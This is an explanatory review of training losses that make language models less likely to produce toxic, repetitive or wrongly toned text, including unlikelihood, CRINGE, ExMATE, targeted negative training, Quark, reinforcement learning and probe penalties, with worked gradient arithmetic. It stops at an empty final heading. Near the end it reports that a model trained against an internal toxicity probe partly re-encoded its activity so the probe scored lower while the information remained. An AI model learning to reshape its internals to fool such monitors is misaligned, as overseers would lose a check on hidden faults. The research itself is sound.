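# Contrastive losses for training language models away from unwanted text, and their mixed results on sentiment

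## Why does training on good text leave unwanted text likely?

A language model continues a prompt one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text. Developers train these models to imitate large amounts of existing writing. The output is usually fluent, but it can also be abusive, stuck in a loop, or cheerful when someone wanted it to be serious, and the standard training objective has no term for any of these faults.

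Since about 2019, researchers have proposed objectives that still raise the probability of good text but also lower the probability of text with some named fault. A contrastive loss does this by comparing two whole passages that continue the same prompt, one with the fault and one without, and training the model to give the faultless passage the higher probability. In *CLICK*, Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) tried such a loss on toxic language, sentiment and repetition, which makes their method, Click, a useful test case for this family of methods.

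### From next tokens to whole passages

At each position the network produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability of a whole continuation, called its sequence likelihood, is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

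The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the log probability of the training text. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) gives its gradient, which shows how one training step changes the score of each token. The step raises the score of the token that came next in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability. A correct token at 5% therefore gets an upward push of 0.95, while a wrong token at 4% gets a downward push of only 0.04.

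Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour is", the wanted sample is "a kind man", and the unwanted sample is "a stupid man". The table shows invented probabilities before and after some training on the wanted sample alone, treating each word as one token.

| Continuation | "a" | "kind" or "stupid" | "man" | Sequence likelihood | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a kind man", before | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.30 | 0.0060 | −5.12 |
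| "a stupid man", before | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.30 | 0.0048 | −5.34 |
| "a kind man", after | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0.0480 | −3.04 |
| "a stupid man", after | 0.80 | 0.038 | 0.30 | 0.0091 | −4.70 |

Training doubled the probability of each token in the wanted sample. The extra 0.05 for "kind" came from all the other words that could stand in that place, roughly in proportion to their probabilities, so "stupid" lost only 0.002. Both continuations begin with "a", however, so the unwanted one also gained from the doubling of that token's probability. The wanted sample's lead in log likelihood grew from 0.22 to 1.66, but the likelihood of the unwanted sample, which the training text never contained, still nearly doubled. The table probably understates this increase, because it holds the probability of "man" after "stupid" at 0.30. The network uses the same weights in both contexts, so some of what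 it learned about "man" would probably carry over. At 0.50, the likelihood of the unwanted sample would have more than tripled.

### The same effect in real models

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) observed this pattern in OPT-350M, a small open model. They used dialogue replies that human raters had compared in pairs, trained only on the preferred replies, and tracked the log probability of both kinds. The log probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the preferred ones, and sometimes ended up higher. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the absence of a penalty, since cross-entropy multiplies the term for every token except the correct one by zero. That is only part of the explanation, because the softmax supplies an indirect penalty by lowering the total probability of the other tokens when the correct token's probability rises. A missing penalty can explain why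 the rejected replies do not become much less likely, but something else must make them more likely.

Training on good text probably leaves unwanted text likely because the two are similar. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) trained models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred responses and tracked the log probability of fourteen kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Responses that resembled the training target, whether good or bad, became more likely at first and less likely later, while ungrammatical strings became less likely from the start. Ren attributes this to two opposing effects on every response other than the target. Training raises a response's probability more the closer it is to the target, but also lowers it because all the probabilities must add up to one. The first effect weakens as the target's own probability nears its maximum,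 and the second then dominates. A rude reply and a polite reply to the same question share a topic, grammar and many words, so brief training on the polite one can easily make both more likely.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on good text would suppress all other text in the ideal case where the loss reaches zero. The wanted response then has probability 1 and every other response has probability 0. In the paper's worked example, three responses start with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and cross-entropy training on the first changes these to 1, 0 and 0. In its experiments on programming tasks, confidence in the other responses also fell as confidence in the preferred one rose. But open-ended writing is far from the ideal case, unlike a programming problem paired with one target solution. "My neighbour is" has hundreds of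 acceptable continuations, and the loss cannot reach zero if several of them occur in the training data. Users will also type prompts that nobody trained on.

The loss also does not distinguish an unseen good continuation from an unseen bad one. According to *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), cross-entropy maximises the likelihood of the observed data and does not account for plausible alternatives. A model that generalises has to give some probability to text it was never trained on, and nothing in the objective directs that probability towards acceptable text.

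*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that a model trained on error-free text will still generate factual errors, except in degenerate cases, such as a model that always answers "I don't know" or one that only recites its corpus. The argument does not cover insults or loops, but Welleck and colleagues measured repetition directly in a model trained on human-written passages. When the model continued such passages by choosing the most probable token at every step, 43% of the n-grams (runs of n tokens) in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in the human-written text.

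Welleck and colleagues conclude that the likelihood objective is a primary cause, though they allow that the network's architecture or the nature of human language may contribute. They point to two weaknesses in it. First, the loss covers the whole probability distribution and puts little weight on which token is most likely, even though this kind of generation selects the most likely token. Second, the model always predicts the next token from human-written text during training, but in use it continues its own output, so small mistakes accumulate.

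### Deciding what counts as unwanted

Training a model against a fault requires a definition of the fault. An attribute is a property that a continuation may have, such as toxicity, negative sentiment or excessive repetition. A label function takes a prompt and a continuation and returns 1 for a wanted sample or 0 for an unwanted one. Zheng and colleagues used a different label function for each task. For toxicity, they trained a classifier on human-labelled utterances from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For sentiment, they used an existing classifier from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. For repetition, they calculated the shares of two-, three- and four-token runs that were not repeats, multiplied the three shares together, and labelled the sample wanted if the product exceeded 0.75. About 5% of the human-written training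 text falls below that threshold.

The labels are deliberately binary. A classifier's finer-grained scores may be wrong, and a model trained to raise them would absorb more of the classifier's biases. Human raters, who could replace the classifier, also tend to give discrete judgments.

Binary labels still carry the classifier's mistakes. Much of the work on toxicity relies on Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier from Google. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared its scores with their own judgements and found 88% pairwise agreement on web documents, but 80% on text generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They also cite evidence that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority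 identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Perspective API's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody can run new text through the classifier behind many published scores, so it will be harder to compare new methods with old ones.

### The usual rivals

Given a label function, the simplest remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, selected body of text. If the selection contains only wanted samples and the loss is still cross-entropy, the points above about imitation still apply. Gehman and colleagues found that such training reduced toxicity but did not eliminate it.

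Decoding-time methods change token probabilities during generation without changing the model's weights. GeDi uses a second, attribute-aware model and Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each candidate token is to lead to the wanted attribute. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) introduced DExperts, which adds to each token's score a multiple of the difference between the scores from an "expert" model trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text.

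### How researchers score control

Studies in this literature use four kinds of measurement. The first is how often the attribute appears. For sentiment, researchers usually generate 25 continuations per prompt and report the average share with the target sentiment. For toxicity, they report the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. This measure, which comes from Gehman and colleagues, is much stricter than an average. If every continuation had a 1% chance of being toxic, about 22% of prompts would produce at least one toxic text. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google model, gives a practical reason for this strictness: even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would be a serious problem for many applications. The five models that Gehman and colleagues tested produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% to 60% of non-toxic prompts.

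Researchers measure fluency by output perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token that a larger model assigns to the generated text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens at each step, and lower values suggest more natural text. Scores from different experiments are not comparable because they depend on the model that computes them. Click's toxicity test used a 1.4-billion-parameter chatbot, while its sentiment test used the largest GPT-2. To measure diversity, researchers count the distinct two- and three-token runs among the 25 continuations and divide by the length of the text (Dist-2 and Dist-3). The fourth measurement is human evaluation. In Click's toxicity and sentiment tests, three crowdworkers compared each pair of continuations from two methods and chose the one that better met the goal, the more fluent one,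 and the one more relevant to the prompt.

A method can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. In Click's toxicity test, the fine-tuned chatbot had the best output perplexity, 5.23, but gave at least one toxic reply for 45% of prompts. GeDi reduced that rate to 19%, but its Dist-2 and Dist-3 were 0.14 and 0.15, against 0.40 and 0.46 for the fine-tuned model. It was safer partly because it kept giving much the same reply. Output perplexity does not reveal this repetition, because stock phrases are easy to predict.

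Fine-tuning on good text can also make a model's output much less fluent, even when it doesn't reduce control or diversity. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on positive film reviews and gave it prompts unrelated to films. On neutral prompts, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 80% and diversity did not fall, but output perplexity rose from 29 to 64. The model's continuations tended to turn to films, whatever the prompt.

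Human judges are also needed because, in Click's toxicity and sentiment tests, the same classifier labelled the training samples and graded the results. A model could learn that classifier's quirks and score well without readers noticing any improvement. The human comparisons guard against this, but their precision is limited because each covered 100 prompts and agreement among the raters was only fair to moderate.

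### Suppressing an attribute and producing its opposite

Toxicity and sentiment differ in what the model has to write instead of the unwanted text, although in both cases a label function sorts text into two classes. Almost anything a person might say is non-toxic, so a model can avoid toxicity with a small change of almost any kind. Far fewer continuations of a gloomy opening are positive, so the model has to shift toward those specifically.

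Liu and colleagues tested steering away from unwanted text without a model of wanted text to steer towards, by removing the expert from DExperts and keeping only the anti-expert. This worked well on toxicity. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 19%, compared with 13% for the full method built on models of the same size. It mostly did not work on sentiment. With neutral prompts and a positive target, the anti-expert alone raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 61%, while the full method reached 94%. Both versions did far worse when the prompt's sentiment was the opposite of the target. With negative prompts and a positive target, 4% of continuations were positive using the anti-expert alone and 36% using the full method. Liu and colleagues concluded that steering away from negative sentiment gives too little guidance towards positive sentiment.

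Part of the drop on negative prompts comes from how those prompts were chosen. A prompt counted as negative only if all 25 of GPT-2's own continuations were negative, so the unmodified model produced no positive text for these prompts. In the toxicity data that Zheng and colleagues used for Click, by contrast, the chatbot produced about 5 toxic replies in 20 even when people tried to provoke it, which left about 15 wanted samples for every prompt.

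## Which training objectives besides cross-entropy have been tried?

During cross-entropy training, an unwanted token loses probability only because some other token gains it. Researchers have used labels to go beyond this. Some add a term to the loss that directly lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. Others use the labels to select, weight or mark the training text, or to reward the model's own samples. A few penalise patterns inside the network rather than in the text.

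Direct penalties on unwanted text do not work alone. In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) tried two of them without a cross-entropy term on acceptable text, and after a few steps the model produced only disfluent text. The penalties below therefore all include a second term that keeps acceptable text likely.

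### Unlikelihood

Welleck and colleagues proposed the unlikelihood loss in 2019. It adds −log(1 − p) to the training loss for each unwanted token, where p is the probability the model currently assigns to the token. The penalty is about 0.01 when p is 0.01, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.99. A weight, usually written α or β, scales the penalty relative to the cross-entropy term.

Welleck and colleagues designed the unlikelihood loss to reduce repetition, which a simple rule can detect. Their token-level version trains the model on human-written text and, at each position, penalizes every token that appeared earlier in the passage, except the one that really comes next. This discourages loops and the overuse of common words, which are likely to have appeared earlier. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation and the loss penalizes each token that belongs to a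 repeated n-gram, so the model learns from its own output as well as from human text. For faults such as toxicity, later researchers applied the same penalty to every token of a sample that a label function had marked as unwanted.

The penalty's gradient pushes the unwanted token's score down with strength p, the token's probability. It pushes every other token's score up with strength p × q / (1 − p), where q is that other token's probability, and these upward pushes add up to p. An unwanted token with probability 0.01 therefore gets a downward push of only 0.01, the same push cross-entropy already gives it whenever the training text continues with a different token. This makes the penalty weak against rare tokens, although even rare toxic continuations count heavily in the 25-sample measure of toxicity.

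Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, noticed a further problem when several tokens are unwanted at once. Each token's penalty pushes up all the others, including the unwanted ones. Suppose two unwanted tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. The second token's own penalty pushes it down by 0.1, but the first token's penalty pushes it up by 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.15, so together the penalties make it more likely. Cross-entropy on the correct token pushes it down by another 0.1, so the total push is still downward, but half as strong as with cross-entropy alone.

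### Comparing an unwanted token with an alternative

Jiang and colleagues replaced the penalty with a contrastive token loss, which compares the correct next token with unwanted ones. The loss is log(1 + Σ exp(u − w)), where w is the score of the correct token, u is the score of an unwanted token, and the sum runs over the unwanted tokens. At each position, they treated the preceding 60 tokens as unwanted, since a longer history would include many words that could reasonably recur. The loss falls as the correct token's score rises relative to the unwanted tokens' scores, and it does not affect the scores of the remaining tokens.

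This works for repetition because the training text supplies a correct token at every position, whereas an insulting reply doesn't show what the model should have said instead. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) therefore takes the alternative from the model itself. At each position of an unwanted sample, its method, CRINGE, lists the model's most probable next tokens, leaves out the unwanted one, and samples one of the rest according to their probabilities. The loss is log(1 + exp(u − a)), where u and a are the scores of the unwanted token and the alternative. Its gradient lowers the unwanted token's score and raises the alternative's by the same amount, p / (p + q), where p is the unwanted token's probability and q is the alternative's.

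If the unwanted token has probability 0.01 and the alternative 0.04, CRINGE's push is 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2, which is twenty times the push from unlikelihood. The push depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so this advantage shrinks when the alternative is much more likely than the unwanted token. If the alternative has probability 0.40, the push is only 0.024.

A larger weight on the unlikelihood penalty would close the gap, but it would also push ordinary words down much harder. With a weight of 20, the unwanted token at probability 0.01 would get the same push of 0.2, but an ordinary word at 0.9 in the same unwanted sample would get a push of 18. The push from CRINGE never exceeds 1 before weighting.

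CRINGE does not check that the alternative is acceptable, so it can raise the probability of a second insult if one is among the model's likely next words. Adolphs and colleagues partly address this by training in rounds. After the first round, the model writes new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels them, and the replies join the training data for the next round. An insult that gained probability in one round can then be treated as unwanted in the next. Two rounds gave the best overall results in their tests on toxicity, contradiction and open-ended dialogue.

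### Specifying the whole distribution

Unlikelihood and CRINGE change the probabilities at a position without specifying target values, whereas Zhang and colleagues define an explicit target. They take the reference model's distribution at that position, set the probability of each unwanted token to zero, and scale up the rest so they sum to one. If the unwanted token had probability 0.01, an alternative at 0.04 has a target of 0.04 / 0.99, or about 0.0404. Of all the distributions that rule out the unwanted tokens, this one is closest to the original as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

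Targeted negative training uses text that the reference model has written and that an annotator or classifier has marked token by token. The loss at each token is the divergence between the model's current distribution and a target distribution. At unmarked tokens, the target is the reference model's own distribution, so the loss penalizes any change.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the gradients depend on which direction is used. In the forward direction, the gradient on each token's score is its current probability minus its target probability. An unwanted token has a target of zero, so its gradient is its current probability, p, the same as under unlikelihood. At the first training step, the gradients on all the other tokens match too. If another token later rises above its target, targeted negative training pushes it back down, while the unlikelihood penalty keeps raising it. The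 reverse direction pushes unwanted tokens down harder. The reverse divergence would be infinite for a target of zero, so Zhang and colleagues add one millionth to every target probability. For an unwanted token at 0.01, the first gradient is then about 0.09, compared with 0.01 in the forward direction.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with unlikelihood and with reversed cross-entropy, which trains the model to lower the log probability of unwanted tokens. They used T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters. In one experiment, the model replied to online comments, and a classifier marked toxic words in 8.2% of its replies. In the other, it summarised news articles, and a rule for spotting invented names and facts flagged 21% of the summaries. They chose settings that reduced each fault by at least three quarters, then measured how closely the new outputs matched the old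 ones using BLEU, a word-overlap score from 0 to 100.

| Task and method | Remaining fault | BLEU with old outputs | Outputs with stray question marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, reversed cross-entropy | 1.8% | 13.6 | 136 |
| Toxicity, unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 1,122 |
| Toxicity, targeted negative training (best variant) | 1.0% | 60.2 | 3 |
| Summaries, reversed cross-entropy | 3.1% | 32.8 | 92 |
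| Summaries, unlikelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 324 |
| Summaries, targeted negative training | 3.7% | 49.2 | 67 |

The method reduced toxicity more than either alternative and changed the output much less. On summaries it had no such lead, and its only clear advantage over unlikelihood was that it introduced fewer errors. Lowering a word's probability without specifying a replacement can produce nonsense, such as the stray question marks. With a larger model of one billion parameters, the method again preserved the summaries better up to a 50% reduction in invented content, but further reductions were difficult to achieve with it and easier with the cruder penalties.

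The method also requires annotators to mark individual tokens, and the reference model has to run alongside the new one throughout training. The target scales up the probability of every unmarked token, including any insults the annotators missed.

### ExMATE and the wrong context

A well-worded reply can still be unwanted because it answers the wrong remark. To address this case, Tuan, Albalak and colleagues (2022) built the dataset in *CausalDialogue* from branching conversations in a role-playing game's scripts, and asked crowdworkers to write more branches. The wanted sample pairs a reply with the remark it answered, while the unwanted sample pairs the same reply with another remark that could have been made at that point.

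Tuan and colleagues' loss, ExMATE, is −log P(reply | right remark) + P(reply | wrong remark). The second term uses the probability, written as the exponential of its logarithm. They explain that a penalty on the logarithm would dominate training, since the logarithm changes steeply when a probability is close to zero. For a one-token reply with probability p, the downward push on its score is p × (1 − p). This is 0.0099 at a probability of 0.01, almost the same as with unlikelihood, but it shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1.

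The benefits in dialogue were small. In DialoGPT, a dialogue model based on GPT-2, the perplexity gap between the wrong and right replies grew from 2.33 to 2.68. Human raters scored 100 dialogues from 1 to 5. Scores rose from 3.36 to 3.40 for adapting the reply to the preceding remark and from 3.60 to 3.74 for informativeness, but fell from 3.63 to 3.59 for coherence. Tuan and colleagues attribute the drop in coherence to penalising natural sentences.

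The probability of a whole 20-token reply is usually so small that a penalty based on it would have no effect. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples in Language Models*, instead use the average log probability per token, which makes the penalty the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a four-token reply with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.19, and the gradient on the rare token's logit is 0.19 × 0.99 / 4, or 0.047. Unlikelihood, averaged over the same four tokens, gives 0.0025. ExMATE therefore penalizes the improbable word in an otherwise predictable passage most strongly.

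The next table compares the penalties at a single position, where an unwanted token has probability 0.01, one alternative has 0.04, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.95. Every penalty has a weight of 1, and the table omits the cross-entropy term on wanted text.

| Penalty | Down on the unwanted token | Up on the alternative | Up on all other tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 0.010 | 0.0004 | 0.0096 |
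| CRINGE, if it draws this alternative | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| ExMATE, one-token reply | 0.0099 | 0.0004 | 0.0095 |
| Targeted negative training, forward, first step | 0.010 | 0.0004 | 0.0096 |
| Targeted negative training, reverse, first step | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| Reversed cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

Of all the objectives, reversed cross-entropy pushes hardest against the unwanted token. Its push is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it grows as the token becomes less likely and never settles. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reversed cross-entropy raised the number of word repetitions from 76 to 1,297 on summaries and from 16 to 287 on comments.

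### Do unlikelihood gradients explode?

Tuan and Wang compared the gradients of unlikelihood, ExMATE and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a contrastive loss on sequence likelihood. They state that the unlikelihood gradient on the wanted token explodes when the unwanted token is very likely. The relevant term in their formula is β × p × q / (1 − p), where p and q are the probabilities of the unwanted and wanted tokens at the same position, and β is the penalty weight. The denominator approaches zero as p approaches 1.

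But p and q belong to the same distribution, so q is at most 1 − p and the term is at most β × p. If p is 0.99, q is at most 0.01 and the term is at most 0.99β. The downward push on the unwanted token is also β × p, so the gradient on each token score stays below β, however confident the model is.

As p approaches 1, the loss and its slope with respect to the probability, 1 / (1 − p), both grow without limit. The softmax cancels the slope's growth, because the probability changes with its own score at a rate of p × (1 − p). The calculation can still fail if the computer rounds 1 − p to zero before taking the logarithm. *Pivot-SD* (2026), which uses unlikelihood to train a model that fills in masked words, avoids this by keeping p slightly below 1 in the calculation.

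*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless repeats the claim about exploding gradients for tokens the model predicts confidently, such as punctuation. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a large weight on the penalty can make gradients explode or vanish, and uses a small one. A large weight does produce large gradients, but only in proportion to the weight.

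Near p = 1, unlikelihood causes a problem for tokens that wanted and unwanted samples share. Suppose a comma has probability 0.9 in both kinds of sample, and the penalty has a weight of 1. Cross-entropy on the wanted sample raises the comma's score by 0.1, while unlikelihood on the unwanted sample lowers it by 0.9. The comma's probability falls until the two balance at 0.5, or at 1 / (1 + β) for a penalty of weight β. ExMATE's token-level push would be 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so the comma's score would still rise slightly. Tuan and Wang give this pressure on shared tokens as one reason unlikelihood can easily break a model's language, and their conclusion does not depend on the gradient being infinite.

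Recent variants of unlikelihood mostly try to avoid penalising tokens that good and bad text share. *Pivot-SD* applies the penalty only at selected positions in a wrong answer, since a failed solution often contains valid syntax and correct algebra. Pei and colleagues penalise a token in the model's solution only if a prompt that encourages, for example, careless reasoning makes it more likely than the normal prompt does. They also replace −log(1 − p) with 1 / (2 − p), whose gradient on the token's logit peaks at 0.125 when p is two thirds and returns to zero as p approaches 1. Together with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, these changes raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points for models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

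The evidence that the penalty itself helps is weaker in mathematics. Mu and colleagues first trained models on correct solutions to which they assigned low probability, then added unlikelihood on wrong solutions to which they assigned high probability. With the penalty, average accuracy fell from 26.2% to 25.6% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 38.8% to 37.0% in a 7-billion-parameter one. After a later stage of reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored slightly higher with the penalty (29.0%) than without it (28.4%). Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from the choice of correct solutions.

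### What happened in Tuan and Wang's experiments

Tuan and Wang's analysis assumes that the model's predictions are nearly the same in the wanted and unwanted contexts. This is reasonable at the first token after a shared prompt, but less so once the two replies diverge. They tested the losses on CausalDialogue, where the wanted and unwanted samples contain the same reply after different remarks. They also used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which human raters chose the better of two replies to the same conversation.

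The experiments measured the perplexity of the wanted replies, which is low when the trained model gives those replies a high probability, and "agility", the probability of the wanted sample minus that of the unwanted one. On CausalDialogue, unlikelihood improved agility but gave worse perplexity than cross-entropy alone. ExMATE improved both, while DPO left agility at zero and made perplexity much worse. On HH-RLHF, DPO had the highest agility but much worse perplexity. ExMATE had the lowest perplexity and the second-highest agility, only slightly above that of the remaining methods.

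A few short or very predictable replies can dominate the average agility, because agility subtracts raw probabilities rather than their logarithms. Tuan and Wang therefore also used GPT-4 to choose between replies from 2.8-billion-parameter models trained on HH-RLHF, and GPT-4's choices agreed strongly with those of human judges.

| Comparison | First method preferred | Second method preferred |
|---|---|---|
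| ExMATE against DPO | 47% | 40% |
| ExMATE against cross-entropy, then DPO | 32% | 36% |
| ExMATE, then DPO, against cross-entropy, then DPO | 56% | 38% |

The last comparison is the best evidence for ExMATE, and it supports using ExMATE to replace the cross-entropy stage that usually comes before DPO. The judged comparisons did not include unlikelihood, so they do not show which of the two direct penalties produces better text.

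### Selecting, weighting and marking the training text

Labels can also shape training without penalizing any token. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes several such objectives, applied from the start of training, before the model had learned any unwanted text. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer gave each sentence, or each line of code, a reward for being free of toxicity, personal information or poor formatting.

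Filtering is the simplest of these objectives. Korbak and colleagues averaged the rewards within each document, discarded the documents below a threshold, and trained on the rest with cross-entropy. They repeated the remaining documents to keep the amount of training equal. Discarded documents don't affect the gradient, so filtering has the same limits as any other training on good text alone.

Reward-weighted regression keeps every sentence but multiplies its log probability in the objective by exp(R / β), where R is the reward and β is a constant. If R is minus the probability that a sentence is toxic, a harmless sentence has a weight of 1. With β at 0.5, a sentence that is certain to be toxic has a weight of 0.14. With β at 0.1, its weight is 0.00005, and the method is almost the same as filtering. The weight is always positive, so the model still learns to imitate the toxic sentence,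 but more slowly. Advantage-weighted regression replaces R with the actual reward minus the model's predicted reward, so a sentence counts for more when its reward is higher than predicted.

In conditional training, Korbak and colleagues inserted a special token before each sentence, marking it "good" if its reward reached a threshold and "bad" otherwise. They trained the model on all the sentences with ordinary cross-entropy. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" marker. The model learns what toxic sentences look like, but expects them after the "bad" marker. Marking each sentence worked substantially better than marking whole documents, and conditional training gave the best overall compromise between good behaviour and general ability in their tests.

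The approach depends on the model keeping the two contexts apart. The model uses the same weights for both, so training on "a stupid man" after the "bad" marker could also make the phrase somewhat more likely after the "good" one. The contrast between the markers has to outweigh this effect.

Quark, which Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, developed for existing models, combines markers with repeated sampling. It cycles through the following steps:

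1. The model writes continuations of the training prompts, and a reward function scores them.
2. The method sorts all the continuations collected so far by reward, divides them into five equal groups, and gives each group its own reward token.
3. The model trains with cross-entropy on continuations from every group, each with its group's token in front. A KL penalty at every position discourages departures from the reference model.
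4. The model writes new continuations after the token for the best group, and these join the collection.

The groups are relative, so the least toxic fifth of the continuations gets the best token even if most of the early ones are toxic. As better continuations accumulate, the standard for that group rises. Lu and colleagues used the method to reduce toxicity, repetition and unwanted sentiment, putting the best token in front of every test prompt.

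### Rewarding and penalising the model's own samples

Reinforcement learning also starts from the model's own samples, but it uses the reward directly to adjust their probabilities. Training raises the log probability of a continuation that scores better than expected and lowers it for one that scores worse. This can ruin the text, since the model may find strange phrases that happen to score highly, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model. In the version that Lu and colleagues describe, a continuation with reward r receives r − β × log(P / P₀), where P is its sequence likelihood under the current model and P₀ is its likelihood under the reference model. If β is 0.1, the penalty for a continuation that has become ten times as likely is 0.23.

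In a simple case, this method is close to the direct penalties. Suppose a continuation is one token long, the reward is 0 for the unwanted token and 1 for any other, and there is no drift penalty. If the unwanted token has probability p, the expected reward is 1 − p, and the average push on that token is p × (1 − p), the same as in ExMATE. At a probability of 0.01, the push is again 0.0099.

In practice, 99 samples in 100 do not contain the unwanted token, so most of the training information about rare faults comes from the few samples that contain them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) introduces RePULSe, which adapts a second source of samples during training to keep finding continuations with low rewards. It lowers the log probability of those continuations alongside standard reinforcement learning. This extra term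 is reversed cross-entropy, with its push of 1 − p on each sampled token, so its weight needs careful control.

The drift penalty also connects reinforcement learning to targeted negative training. Zhang and colleagues point out that the best possible model under such a penalty gives each continuation a probability proportional to P₀ × exp(r / β). With rewards of 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, every unwanted continuation becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the wanted ones, which keep their original proportions. This is nearly the target that Zhang and colleagues specify directly, applied to whole continuations, though in practice training may stop far short of it.

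### Penalising internal activity

Some faults, such as lies, are hard to recognise in text because they may read exactly like honest mistakes. Researchers have therefore tried to train models against a probe, a small classifier applied to the network's internal activity instead of its output. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this on toxicity, where they could easily check the result. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, before any safety training.

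Their probe was a logistic regression on the activations of the twentieth layer, averaged over the tokens of a reply. They trained it on 500 replies that a text classifier had labelled. For fine-tuning, they froze the probe and used the loss L + λ × t, where L is the cross-entropy loss, t is the probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity, and λ is a weight. The gradient of the added term passes back through the probe into the first twenty layers. It does not directly affect the later layers or target particular tokens.

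The penalty had little effect. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic online comments to see whether it could learn from them without becoming more toxic. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. Since they tested 100 prompts in a single run, the difference is three replies and could easily be chance. When they used ten probes and varied λ from 1 to 1,000, the rate moved between 32% and 42% with no steady trend.

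The design may explain the weak result. The probe scored the network's activity while it processed toxic training comments. Those comments stay toxic whatever the network does, so the penalty can fall just because the network represents them differently. This seems to have happened to a small degree. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the probe's accuracy at separating toxic from harmless replies was 0.942 after training against it and 0.974 after training without it. A new probe trained afterwards reached 0.973, which suggests the information about toxicity was still there in a slightly different form.

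Wehner and Fritz had more success when they used the probe only to label replies. The model wrote five replies to each prompt, the probe picked the least and most toxic, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. Labels from an ordinary text classifier brought the rate down to 11%, so the probe offered no advantage on a fault visible in the text. It might have an advantage on hidden faults such as deception, which they did not test.

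### The objectives compared

| Objective | Data it needs | What it pushes down | What it pushes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Wanted text | Every token except the correct one, in proportion to its probability | The correct next token |
| Unlikelihood | Wanted text, and unwanted tokens or samples | Each unwanted token, with strength p | All other tokens, in proportion to their probability |
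| Contrastive token loss | Wanted text, with recent tokens treated as unwanted | Recent tokens | The correct next token |
| CRINGE | Wanted and unwanted samples, and a classifier for later rounds | Each token of an unwanted sample | One likely alternative from the model's own predictions |
| ExMATE | Wanted and unwanted samples | The probability of the unwanted sample | The wanted sample, and slightly all other tokens |
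| Targeted negative training | The model's own text with unwanted tokens marked, and a reference model | Marked tokens, and any token above its target | Other tokens, towards their original proportions |
| Filtering | A label for each document | Nothing directly | The documents that remain |
| Reward-weighted regression | A reward for each sentence | Nothing directly | All sentences, those with high rewards most |
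| Conditional training | A label for each sentence | Nothing directly | Each sentence after its own marker |
| Quark | The model's own samples with rewards, and a reference model | Departures from the reference model | Each sample after its group's reward token |
| Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty | The model's own samples with rewards, and a reference model | Samples with lower rewards than expected, and drift | Samples with higher rewards than expected |
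| Probe penalty | Training text and a trained probe | Internal activity that the probe classifies as toxic | The training text, through cross-entropy |

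## How does a contrastive loss on sequence likelihood work?

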